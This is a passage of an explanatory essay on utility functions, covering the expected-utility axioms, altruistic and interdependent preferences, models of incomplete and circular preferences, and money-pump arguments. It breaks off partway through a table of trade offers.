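# Inconsistent and interdependent preferences: what utility functions can and cannot represent

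## What a utility function represents, and what it leaves open

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might face, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. Economists use these functions to predict what people will choose, and philosophers use them to define consistent choice. If someone's preferences conflict so that their options can't be ranked from best to worst, no utility function can represent those preferences. People who care how friends, children or strangers fare, and sometimes accept a loss so that somebody else gains, can usually still be described as maximising utility, because the numbers represent all of their preferences, including those about other people.

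### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function uses numbers to represent an agent's preference relation, which specifies whether the agent considers one option at least as good as another. This comparison defines both strict preference and indifference. If Ana considers curry at least as good as soup, but not soup at least as good as curry, she strictly prefers curry. If she considers each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent.

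The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions under which these comparisons form an ordering. Completeness means that the agent can rank any two options, ties included. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Both conditions can be disputed. For instance, it is doubtful that everyone can compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, as completeness requires.

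Suppose Ana ranks curry above soup and soup above cold porridge. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, suggests picturing such a ranking on lined paper, with better options on higher rows and ties on the same row. Ana's preferences are complete, so every meal has a row, and transitive, so no meal needs more than one. She can number the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. For example, she could give curry, soup and porridge the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 7 and −4. Each such numbering is a utility function for the same preferences.

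Utility in this sense is ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers carries information. For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Infinite sets need a further technical condition. Hausman warns that utility only marks a place in a ranking and is not a good that people pursue. Curry has a higher number than soup because Ana prefers it, and the number is not her reason for choosing it.

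Ordinal numbers also cannot be meaningfully averaged. In the encyclopedia's example, one fifty-fifty gamble is between options numbered 2 and 4, and another is between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5. The second gamble now seems better, although the agent's preferences have not changed.

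### Lotteries and the four axioms

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to measure how far apart two options are. Suppose that Ana can choose between soup for certain and a lottery that yields curry with some probability and porridge otherwise. If she is indifferent when the probability of curry is three quarters, soup is three quarters of the way from porridge to curry on her utility scale. With porridge at 0 and curry at 1, soup has a utility of 0.75. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

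Someone who put porridge at 1 and curry at 5 would have to put soup at 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. Utility of this kind is cardinal, which means the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, as they can for temperature, but the ratios between gaps are fixed. On both scales, the step from soup to curry is a third of the step from porridge to soup.

This procedure assumes that Ana values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences fit this assumption exactly when they satisfy four axioms.

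1. Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, ties included.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u on the outcomes represents them, meaning that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

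Many people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so accept a tiny chance of being killed by a car. Their choice fits continuity when C is ten dollars, B is the status quo and A is death, even though continuity sounds false to them in that case because they think no chance of dying is worth ten dollars.

Independence has a counterexample that is harder to dismiss, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between a gamble that pays 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and one that pays 2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many of the same people choose the gamble that pays 2,500.

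No utility function fits that pair of choices. If the utility of winning nothing is set at 0, taking the certain sum implies that 0.34 × u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500), because the 66 tickets that pay the same under both options cancel out. Trying for the 2,500 in the other choice implies the reverse. People who choose this way often explain that it would be galling to end up with nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars. Decision theorists still disagree about whether this is a good reason.

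The theorem establishes what follows if preferences satisfy the axioms, and Allais's example is evidence that some people's do not. It does not imply that anybody calculates expected utility. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory*, rational agents act as if they maximise expected utility, and need not even have the concept. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that theorems of this type cannot justify the rule that people ought to act as expected utility maximisers. At the least, anyone who uses the theorem to support that rule needs a separate argument that reason requires preferences to satisfy the axioms.

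The theorem also leaves comparisons between people open. Ana and her friend Ben might rank the meals in the same order and both be indifferent at three quarters, yet curry could be a delight to Ana and merely the least bad of the three to Ben. Their matching numbers therefore don't determine whether a curry would do more good for Ana or for Ben.

### Three meanings of one word

Much of the confusion over altruism comes from the history of the word "utility". Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces it from plain usefulness to Jeremy Bentham's narrower sense, a thing's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. The economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition. After Jevons, economists began to use "utility" to mean a person's own good, and later added the technical meaning. The word now has at least three uses.

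One interpretation treats utility as a summary of choices. Paul Samuelson, in work that began in 1938, wanted to remove unobservable states of mind from the theory of consumer choice. If a shopper takes x when she could have had y, she has "revealed" that x is at least as good for her as y. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can construct a complete and transitive ranking from them, and utility is a numbering of that ranking. Completeness is almost guaranteed on this view, since a person faced with options always does something.

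Hausman objects to defining preference by choice because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when she is alive and he could still elope with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would have preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd. People also have preferences about matters they will never get to choose, such as whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico.

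Objections like these are a reason to use utility differently, as a summary of all-things-considered preference. A preference in this sense is a judgement that, together with beliefs, explains what a person does. It reflects everything that matters to her when she compares the options, including her taste in food, her loyalties and her moral views. Most philosophers and decision theorists understand preference this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

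The remaining use of "utility" is for welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for her. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks nobody should use the word this way, because people then infer facts about welfare from a function that only represents preferences. In his example, a person's days are better the more hours of philosophy they contain. One hour for certain may well be better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. If her preferences follow her good, she will prefer the certain hour. Her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility will then rise less for the second hour than for the first, even though each hour adds the same amount of good, because the utility scale also reflects her attitude to risk.

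Kenneth Arrow had observed by 1951 that one could replace the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale with its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected value of the square root of the new scale. The original scale is more convenient, but that gives it no special ethical standing. John Harsanyi disagreed, holding that these functions express how much importance people attach to their various needs and interests. Broome replies that Harsanyi's argument rests on the word "utility" itself, though he allows that Harsanyi had a better argument available. Arrow's observation seems enough to show that the theorem alone cannot settle whether the functions measure importance.

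The claim that everybody always maximises their own utility can be read in two ways. If utility summarises choices, the claim is true of anyone whose choices are consistent, and it carries no information about motives. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, calls this "definitional egoism": a consistent person will appear to maximise her own utility whether she is an egoist or "a raving altruist". If utility means welfare, it is a strong claim about human psychology, and probably false. Sen quotes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Yet Edgeworth thought that actual people were mostly "impure" egoists.

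A utility function can represent a generous person's preferences, but this doesn't make generosity selfishness in disguise. That conclusion changes the meaning of "utility" from a representation of preferences to the person's own welfare. Calling altruists irrational is a related mistake, because it judges their choices by their welfare, when the theory requires only that their choices fit their preferences.

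Sen objected that economists expect a single ordering to represent too much. In the passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he doubted that one ranking can at once reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her view of what should be done and describe what she does. His deeper objection was that acting on a commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", as quoted in *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016).

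### Giving without inconsistency

The four axioms constrain how preferences fit together, but they leave open what the preferences are about, including whose good an outcome serves. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that "captures everything that the agent cares about". If Ana cares about Ben, then "Ana has 8 units" is an incomplete outcome for her, though "Ana has 8 and Ben has 5" may be complete.

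Two terms keep the accounting straight. Private utility, written u, is how well a person's own outcome serves them, leaving out any concern for others. Total utility, written U, represents the person's whole ranking, concern for others included. Suppose that Ana gives Ben's private utility half the weight of her own:

U(Ana) = u(Ana) + ½ × u(Ben)

She can give up 2 units of private utility so that Ben gains 5. Her total utility would rise by −2 + ½ × 5 = 0.5, so she prefers to give. She would make the same choice with any weight on Ben's utility above 0.4, but with a weight of 0.3 she would keep her 2 units. If she ranks lotteries over these joint outcomes by the expected value of U, she satisfies all four axioms, since the theorem's converse also holds.

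In *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) make the same distinction in different terms, calling value functions "traditional" when they represent a person's own outcomes and "altruistic" when they represent the whole. They argue that altruism is compatible with rational choice and only requires a function with more than one attribute.

The sum puts Ana's and Ben's units on one scale, which the theorem alone does not justify, but the comparison is made only within Ana's ranking. If Ben's private utility is measured in units half the size, his gain doubles to 10 and her weight on it halves to a quarter, so her total utility still rises by 0.5. The weight reflects how she trades his gains against her losses and is not an impartial measure of who benefits more. Simon and colleagues likewise compare people only within one individual's preferences.

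Ana's choices look inconsistent if an observer records only her own outcomes. She takes 10 units over 8 when nobody else is affected, but 8 over 10 when taking 8 also gives Ben 5. Her choices are consistent once Ben's outcomes are included. If each unit Ben receives counts half as much to Ana as one of her own, her total utility is 10 when she gets 10 and he gets nothing, 8 when she gets 8 and he gets nothing, and 10.5 when she gets 8 and he gets 5. She chose the option with the higher total each time.

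Compare a coffee drinker whom Gustafsson describes. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and where she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there her sweet tooth wins. Call the cups A, B and C, with one, two and three lumps. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which would make A's number greater than itself. Changing the unit or the zero does not help. (A trader who knew her preferences might also charge her for each step round the circle.)

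Hausman considers whether she could escape the way Ana did, by describing the outcomes more fully. If C is "three lumps when the alternative was one" in one comparison and "three lumps when the alternative was two" in the other, her preferences no longer form a circle. But any circle can be removed this way, so transitivity would no longer rule anything out. Hausman adopts Broome's remedy, which is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Ben's 5 units easily pass that test, but which cup stood beside the one she drank seems not to. The test adds a judgement about good reasons to a theory that was supposed to be purely formal, and there will be hard cases, such as the person in Allais's example who says that winning nothing after refusing a sure thing is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing.

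Dependence on others changes what a person ranks, but it does not prevent a consistent ranking. The same person's preferences can also be inconsistent, and then no ranking exists. A mother who cares only about how her three children fare might prefer division A of her estate to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle, rather than her concern for her children, would prevent any total utility function from representing her preferences.

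## Models of incomplete and circular preferences

An agent's preferences conflict most sharply when it holds both a utility function u and its opposite, −u. Suppose Ana both longs for company and dreads it. If u counts the guests, it ranks a crowded evening above a quiet one, and −u reverses that ranking. These two functions alone don't determine Ana's preferences, because she could combine them in several ways.

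Ana could add the two utility functions, u and −u. Every evening then scores u − u = 0, so she is indifferent between a crowd and an empty house. Indifference to everything is a complete and transitive ranking, so her preferences are consistent. Changing the weights doesn't bring the conflict back. For example, three quarters of u plus one quarter of −u equals half of u, which ranks evenings exactly as u does.

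She could instead count one evening as at least as good as another only when both functions agree. They agree only when the two evenings have the same number of guests. Any other pair has no ranking at all, not even a tie. Or she could let the functions take turns, inviting twenty people when u governs and cancelling the party when −u does. On each occasion she has a complete ranking, but from one occasion to the next her choices reverse. (The two functions might belong to selves at different dates, but they need not.)

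All three agents are "contradictory" in some everyday sense, but they behave differently. Suppose that a bottle of good wine adds 1 to both functions, and that Ana can have ten guests with the wine or an empty house without it. If she adds the functions, the crowded evening scores 2 against 0, so she chooses it. If both functions must agree, the options remain unranked, because the crowded evening still scores −9 against 0 under −u. If the functions take turns, the wine makes no difference, and she picks the crowd under u and the empty house under −u. Turn-taking also predicts, as the agreement rule does not, that Ana will never choose five guests when offered none, five or ten.

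### Gaps in a ranking

Economists have developed the agreement rule into a general theory of incomplete preferences. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that drops this axiom. He thought completeness was the most questionable of the axioms because it describes people inaccurately and is hard to accept as a requirement of reason.

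Aumann used a single utility function. If the agent prefers X to Y, then X has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. The agent won't reject the option with the highest expected utility, because any option she preferred to it would have a higher one. But the function alone doesn't show which options she can't compare. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his original theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of the continuity assumption.

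A set of utility functions can also record the gaps in incomplete preferences. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that for any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other standard axioms, complete or not, there is a set of utility functions such that X is at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. The result requires the prizes to form a compact metric space, a condition met by any finite list of prizes and any range of money with fixed limits, such as 0 to 1,000 dollars.

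Preferences defined by a set of functions satisfy the remaining axioms. Transitivity holds because if every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z. Independence holds because mixing X and Y with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between their expected utilities without changing its sign. The hard part of the theorem is proving the converse, that any preferences satisfying these axioms can be represented by some set of functions.

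Dubra and colleagues also show that the set of functions is essentially unique. Roughly speaking, two sets that represent the same preferences can differ only in the zero and unit of their functions and in whether they include weighted averages of other functions in the set. Adding such an average doesn't change the preferences represented, because if X scores at least as high as Y on two functions, it also does so on any weighted average of them.

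Suppose Ana scores jobs out of ten for pay and for free time, but can't say how much of one is worth how much of the other. A set of two utility functions, one for each score, represents her preferences.

| Job | Pay | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| A-plus | 7 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 6 |

A-plus pays more than A and leaves more time, so Ana prefers it. She can't rank either one against B, because both pay more than B but leave less time.

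This pattern is impossible if Ana is indifferent between A and B, because anything better than A would then also be better than B, and she would prefer A-plus to B. A gap in her preferences is therefore different from indifference. She can flip a coin in either case, but if she is indifferent, the smallest bonus will settle the choice, whereas if there is a gap, even a bonus that clearly improves A may not make it better than B.

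A large enough bonus would settle the comparison, and so might a little more certainty about Ana's priorities. Suppose she decides that pay deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, a range whose width measures how undecided she is. At 40 per cent, A scores 3.6, A-plus 4.6 and B 4.4. At 60 per cent, the scores are 4.4, 5.4 and 3.6. A-plus now beats B at both ends of the range, and so everywhere between them, but A and B remain unranked.

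A person with incomplete preferences can prefer a gamble to a sure option even if she prefers neither of the gamble's possible results to that option. Suppose there is also a job C that scores 3 on both pay and time. Ana ranks neither A nor B above C, since C leaves more time than A and pays more than B. But a coin flip between A and B has an expected score of 4 on both counts, so she prefers the coin flip to C. Under any fixed weighting of pay and time, at least one of A and B scores 4 or more, while C scores 3. So a person who knows she has some definite trade-off, but hasn't yet worked out what it is, has a reason to reject C when all three jobs are available, even though comparing the jobs in pairs wouldn't reveal it.

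Utility intervals can also represent gaps in preferences. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, give conditions under which each option has a range of utilities instead of a single number. In an interval model, the agent prefers one option to another when its whole range lies higher. Ana's three jobs fit this model, since A could have a range from 1 to 2, A-plus from 3 to 4, and B from 1.5 to 3.5. But intervals can't represent her preferences if there is also a job B-plus, scoring 3 on pay and 7 on free time, which she prefers to B but can't rank against A. If the top of A's range is no higher than the top of B's, then B-plus lies wholly above A, although Ana can't rank those two. If the top of B's range is lower, then A-plus lies wholly above B, and she can't rank those two either. Intervals suit someone whose judgement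 is imprecise, while a set of utility functions suits someone torn between considerations such as pay and free time.

Gaps can also come from the observer's ignorance or from uncertain beliefs. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, lists three situations in which completeness may be inappropriate: an analyst has only partial information about someone's preferences, the person has a limited ability to tell options apart, or several decision makers disagree. He also allows the agent's probabilities to be imprecise, so he represents preferences with a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function, instead of a set of utility functions alone. If the agent's preferences become complete, the set shrinks to a single pair. An analyst who finds a large set should check whether Ana is torn between the options or has not been asked enough questions.

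A multi-utility model rules out Ana taking A when A-plus is available, having circular preferences, or reversing a preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both options. It doesn't predict whether she will take A or B. The more functions the set contains, the less the model rules out, and with the set containing u and −u it rules out almost nothing. Adding a function to explain every surprising choice soon has the same result.

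### Circles inside one person

The agreement rule requires unanimity. A majority is easier to reach, but majority rule can produce circular preferences. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that we should expect such preferences when people judge options by many criteria. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), many participants in May's study of choices between prospective partners showed the same cycle among candidates who each lacked one of intelligence, looks and wealth.

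The scores below, where 3 is best, show how this can happen.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose someone compares candidates two at a time and prefers the one who is ahead on more criteria. X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Each criterion ranks the three candidates consistently, but the person prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same paradox in majority voting in the eighteenth century. Here, one person's criteria take the place of the voters.

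The circle depends on counting wins and ignoring their size. If the person added the scores, every candidate would total 6 and she would be indifferent. Different scores could break the tie but could not produce a circle, because totals are numbers and numbers have a consistent order.

May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences "even to an approximation". His mechanism shows why a sensible person might have circular preferences, but his conclusion also depends on how often people have them, which experiments would have to measure.

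Majority rule explains preferences only to the extent that there is evidence for the criteria. If the criteria are known to be intelligence, looks and wealth, majority rule is incompatible with preferring a candidate who is behind on two of them. But an observer who can invent criteria can account for any pattern of strict preferences between pairs. To make X beat Y without changing any other comparison, the observer adds two criteria. One ranks X first, Y second and everything else below them in some order. The other ranks everything else first, in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y. The two criteria cancel out on every pair except X and Y. By adding two such criteria for each preference, the observer can fit any circle.

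### A number for each pair

To represent circular preferences, the American decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in work of the 1980s, gave a number to each pair of options instead of to each option. His function φ(x, y) measures how strongly the agent prefers x to y. She prefers x when φ(x, y) is positive, prefers y when it is negative, and is indifferent when it is zero. Swapping the options reverses the sign:

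φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x)

To compare two lotteries, Fishburn averages φ over every pairing of a prize from one with a prize from the other, weighting each pairing by the product of the two probabilities. If φ(x, y) equals u(x) − u(y) for some function u, the agent maximises expected utility. Otherwise, φ(x, y), φ(y, z) and φ(z, x) can all be positive.

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, gives φ a psychological meaning. A person who gets one prize and sees that she could have had another feels regret or relief, and the strength of the feeling depends on the difference in value between the prizes. The theory also assumes that the feeling grows faster than the difference, so missing a prize worth two units more is more than twice as bad as missing one worth one unit more.

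The table of candidates can also illustrate regret theory. X, Y and Z are now gambles, the columns are three equally likely tickets, and the entries are the values of the prizes. Suppose a difference of one unit counts as 1 and a difference of two counts as 4. X is ahead of Y by one unit on two tickets and behind by two on the other, so the total is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, and the agent prefers Y to X. By the same calculation, she prefers Z to Y and X to Z. Her preferences form a cycle in the opposite direction to the majority's, because majority rule gives large and small differences the same weight, while regret theory gives large differences more weight than their size. Ordinary addition weights each difference by its size and produces a tie.

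The three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes, so the agent's preferences between them depend entirely on what she would have won with the same ticket had she chosen differently. If each gamble were settled by a separate draw, any prize from one could occur alongside any prize from another, and the differences would cancel. For separate draws, regret theory is a special case of Fishburn's rule in which φ depends only on the difference in value between the two prizes.

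Someone with circular preferences seems to have nothing satisfactory to choose when all the options are available at once. Fishburn's model gives her a way out through lotteries. Suppose she prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, each with a strength of 1. Compare x with a lottery that gives each option a probability of one third:

φ(lottery, x) = ⅓ × φ(x, x) + ⅓ × φ(y, x) + ⅓ × φ(z, x) = 0 − ⅓ + ⅓ = 0

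The lottery ties with x and, by symmetry, with y and z. It therefore ties with any mixture of them, so nothing beats it. It is the only lottery with this property. If another lottery gives the options probabilities a, b and c, then x beats it by b − c, y beats it by c − a, and z beats it by a − b. These three numbers add up to zero, so unless a, b and c are equal, at least one is positive.

Unequal strengths of preference change the probabilities. If the strengths are 1 for x over y, 2 for y over z and 3 for z over x, the unbeaten lottery gives x a probability of 2/6, y 3/6 and z 1/6. This lottery has the same form as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors. It works only if the agent cannot choose again. If the draw gives her x, she would rather have z. Whether that makes her irrational or merely exploitable depends on the argument about money pumps.

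Fishburn's model allows any preferences among options whose outcomes are certain, because φ can have any pattern of signs. It restricts only preferences involving lotteries. For example, an agent who prefers one lottery to each of two others must also prefer it to every mixture of those two. Regret theory is more restrictive because it also rules out choosing a gamble that pays less than the alternative on every ticket.

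Fishburn gave up transitivity along with independence, but theories that weaken only independence keep a single complete ranking. In rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, the weight on a prize depends on its probability and its rank among the possible prizes. For example, a person facing the Allais choices might have utility equal to dollars and give chances of 33, 34 and 99 per cent the weights 0.30, 0.305 and 0.95. The gamble between 2,500, 2,400 and nothing is then worth 0.30 × 2,500 + (0.95 − 0.30) × 2,400 = 2,310, less than the certain 2,400. In the other choice, the 33 per cent chance of 2,500 is worth 750 and the 34 per cent chance of 2,400 is worth 732. Expected utility cannot fit this pair of preferences, but rank-dependent utility can, while still giving every gamble a single value. When utility equals money, rank-dependent utility becomes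 the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk. *Yaari's Dual Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Maccheroni, 2004) extends that theory to incomplete preferences, so an agent can violate both independence and completeness.

### Choosing by several orderings

The models so far describe preferences between two options at a time. People often choose from longer menus, where their choices can depend on the other options available. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, studied agents who have several complete orderings and apply one of them to each menu. This is the turn-taking version of the agent with u and −u. An agent's choices fit a collection of orderings if each option she chooses is the best on its menu according to at least one ordering in the collection.

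In one of their examples, an agent acts as morally as possible unless the most moral option would leave her too badly off, in which case she does whatever is best for herself. Suppose Ana has 100 dollars and insists on keeping at least 50. If she can give 10 dollars or nothing, she gives 10. If she can also give 100, the most moral option would leave her with nothing, so she does what is best for herself and gives nothing. Adding a more generous option therefore reduces what she gives. No single ordering fits both choices, because the first ranks giving 10 above giving nothing and the second ranks it below.

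Ana can be partly selfish and partly moral and still have a utility function. Suppose she uses a similar rule, but follows morality only if she can give enough, say at least 20 dollars, and otherwise follows her own interest. A single ordering then describes her choices. Gifts of 20 dollars or more rank first, with larger gifts higher, and smaller gifts rank below them in order of her own interest. The earlier rule has no such ordering because it lets an option she won't take decide which standard she applies to the rest.

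With enough orderings, this kind of model can fit any pattern of choices, and Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 orderings always suffice for N options. They take an option b that the agent does not choose from the full menu and, for each other option, an ordering that ranks that option first and b second. If she chooses something other than b from a menu, the ordering that ranks her choice first explains it. If she chooses b, the menu must lack some other option, because she does not choose b from the full menu. In the ordering that ranks the missing option first, b is then the best available option.

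Two orderings are therefore enough to explain any choices from three options. In an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer chooses chicken over steak, but chooses steak when the menu also has frog's legs. A natural explanation is that frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen, where steak is worth ordering. Under the construction in the proof, she instead ordered chicken because she wanted frog's legs and there weren't any. Both explanations use two orderings, but only the first is useful for understanding the customer.

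The number of orderings needed to explain someone's choices is more informative for larger sets. As N grows, the proportion of all possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 orderings can explain tends to zero, so it is a striking regularity if two orderings explain someone's choices from every menu drawn from thirty options. Specifying the orderings makes the model stricter still. If they are u and −u, for example, Ana can never choose the middle-sized party.

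The number of orderings can also be misleading. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake is easy to understand if she doesn't want to look greedy. But explaining her choices from N slices by slice size alone requires log₂ N orderings, rounded up, which is three for eight slices and four for sixteen. Kalai and colleagues admit that their approach is crude. They agree that an explanation's appeal also depends on how simply one can say when each ordering applies, and that an observer who knows the guest's motive should include it in the description of the options.

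*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) models an agent who applies the same criteria in the same sequence to every menu, instead of picking a different ordering for each. Each criterion eliminates some of the remaining options, and the criteria need not be complete or transitive. An earlier version of the article, *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2005), describes an arbitrator who rejects any division that is worse for everyone than another available division, and then chooses the fairest of the rest.

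Suppose the arbitrator must divide benefits between two people, and a smaller gap between them is fairer. Division a gives them 4 and 4, b gives them 3 and 6, and c gives them 9 and 5. He chooses a over b, and b over c, because neither division in either pair is better for both people and the one he chooses is fairer. He chooses c over a because both people do better. His choices form a cycle, although both of his criteria are sensible. When all three divisions are available, c eliminates a, and he then chooses b because it is fairer than c. The order of the criteria matters. An agent who applied u and then −u would always follow u, because −u could never separate options that u had left tied.

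A fixed sequence of criteria can produce circular choices, but it cannot reject an option that wins every pairwise comparison. If b beats each of the other options in a pairwise comparison, no criterion ever eliminates b, however many criteria there are, and b eventually eliminates every option that another has not already eliminated. Manzini and Mariotti show that any choices that no single ordering can explain must contain a circle, the rejection of an option that wins every pairwise comparison, or both, and their model can accommodate only the circles.

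They also show that a pair of criteria can explain a person's choices if and only if the choices meet two conditions. First, an option chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen from the two menus combined. Second, if a diner picks steak over fish when these are the only dishes, and still picks steak when a long list of pizzas is added, she must not pick fish when only some of those pizzas are added.

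No fixed sequence of criteria can produce Ana's donation choices. She gives 10 dollars when the alternative is to give nothing, and also when the only alternative is to give 100, because giving 100 would ruin her. But when all three options are available, she gives nothing, even though she chooses 10 over each of the others when those are the only two options. Two orderings and a rule for switching between them do describe her choices exactly.

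## The argument that inconsistent preferences can be exploited

The coffee drinker who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, but that isn't obviously a fault. The best-known argument that it is a fault uses a money pump, a series of trades that she finds acceptable individually but that together leave her worse off by her own ranking. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey.

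Suppose that she holds A and a trader charges a fee of 1 for each swap.

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 3 |

In each trade, she prefers what she gets to what she gives up, yet she ends with the cup she started with and has paid 3. If her preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the same trades.

The fee has to be small enough that she would still rather have C and pay 1 than keep A, and likewise for the other swaps. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson assumes that such a fee always exists, because anyone who prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin. A person who cares only about whole coins might not value a swap enough to pay one, but the trader could then charge her a small chance of losing a coin.

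The argument is meant to apply even if she will probably never meet such a trader. Gustafsson assumes that rationality can't depend on luck, so if her preferences would force her into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Someone who thinks that rationality means doing well in the situations people actually face will reject this assumption.

### An agent who thinks ahead

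If the coffee drinker doesn't know which offers are coming, her loss may show only that the trader knew more than she did. The argument therefore has to assume that she knows the whole series in advance. But then she can work backwards. She knows that she would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave her with A and a bill of 3. She prefers to stop after the first, with C and a bill of 1. She therefore makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid 1 for a cup she wanted more than A.

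Gustafsson accepts this objection and replaces the classic pump with one that he and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020, in which accepting any offer ends the trading. The coffee drinker again holds A. The trader first offers to leave for a fee of 1. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B without a fee, and if she refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C.

She would accept C at the last offer, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore get her C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept B. Refusing to pay the fee would therefore get her B, and she prefers A with a fee of 1 to B. So she pays 1 to keep A, although she could have kept it for nothing by refusing three times. (A short-sighted agent with the same preferences would do better. She would refuse the fee, refuse B because she prefers A, and then get C for free.)

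An earlier pump for agents with foresight had the trader repeat any offer she refused. It worked only on the strong assumption that she would trust herself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. In the 2020 version, the rational choice ends the trading at once, so she needs to trust herself only as long as she has made no mistake. The same design works for circles of preferences of any length. If small changes in money don't alter her preferences, the trader can also extend the series of offers until she pays more than a million dollars to keep A.

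The argument still relies on the principle that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still open, not on those already lost. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability, and most of the disagreement about money pumps is about this principle.

### The four axioms

An agent without circular preferences may still lack a utility function, so Gustafsson looks for an argument of the same kind for each of the four axioms.

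He begins with completeness. Suppose Ana has job A-plus, which she prefers to job A, but she can't rank either against job B. A trader offers her B in exchange for A-plus, and then A in exchange for B. Her preferences allow both swaps, and if she makes both, she ends up with less pay and less free time than she started with. But her preferences don't require either swap. She might stop at B, and then the trader has only exchanged one job for another.

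Gustafsson first argues that Ana must refuse B. Making both swaps is irrational because she gives up pay and time for nothing, so at least one swap must be irrational. It can't be the swap of B for A, since A-plus is no longer available by then and she doesn't prefer B to A. So it must be the swap of A-plus for B, and whether that swap is rational can't depend on what she does later. From this he derives a rule of caution that one shouldn't exchange what one has for a choice that might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better.

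An agent who follows this rule escapes the simple pump, but Gustafsson describes another that exploits her caution. Ana now starts with A and receives up to four offers. Accepting one ends the trading, and if she refuses all four, she keeps A and pays nothing. She can't rank A against B, and the fees are too small to change that.

| Offer | What Ana has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, minus a fee of 1 |
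| 2 | A, minus a fee of 2 |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | B, minus a fee of 1 |

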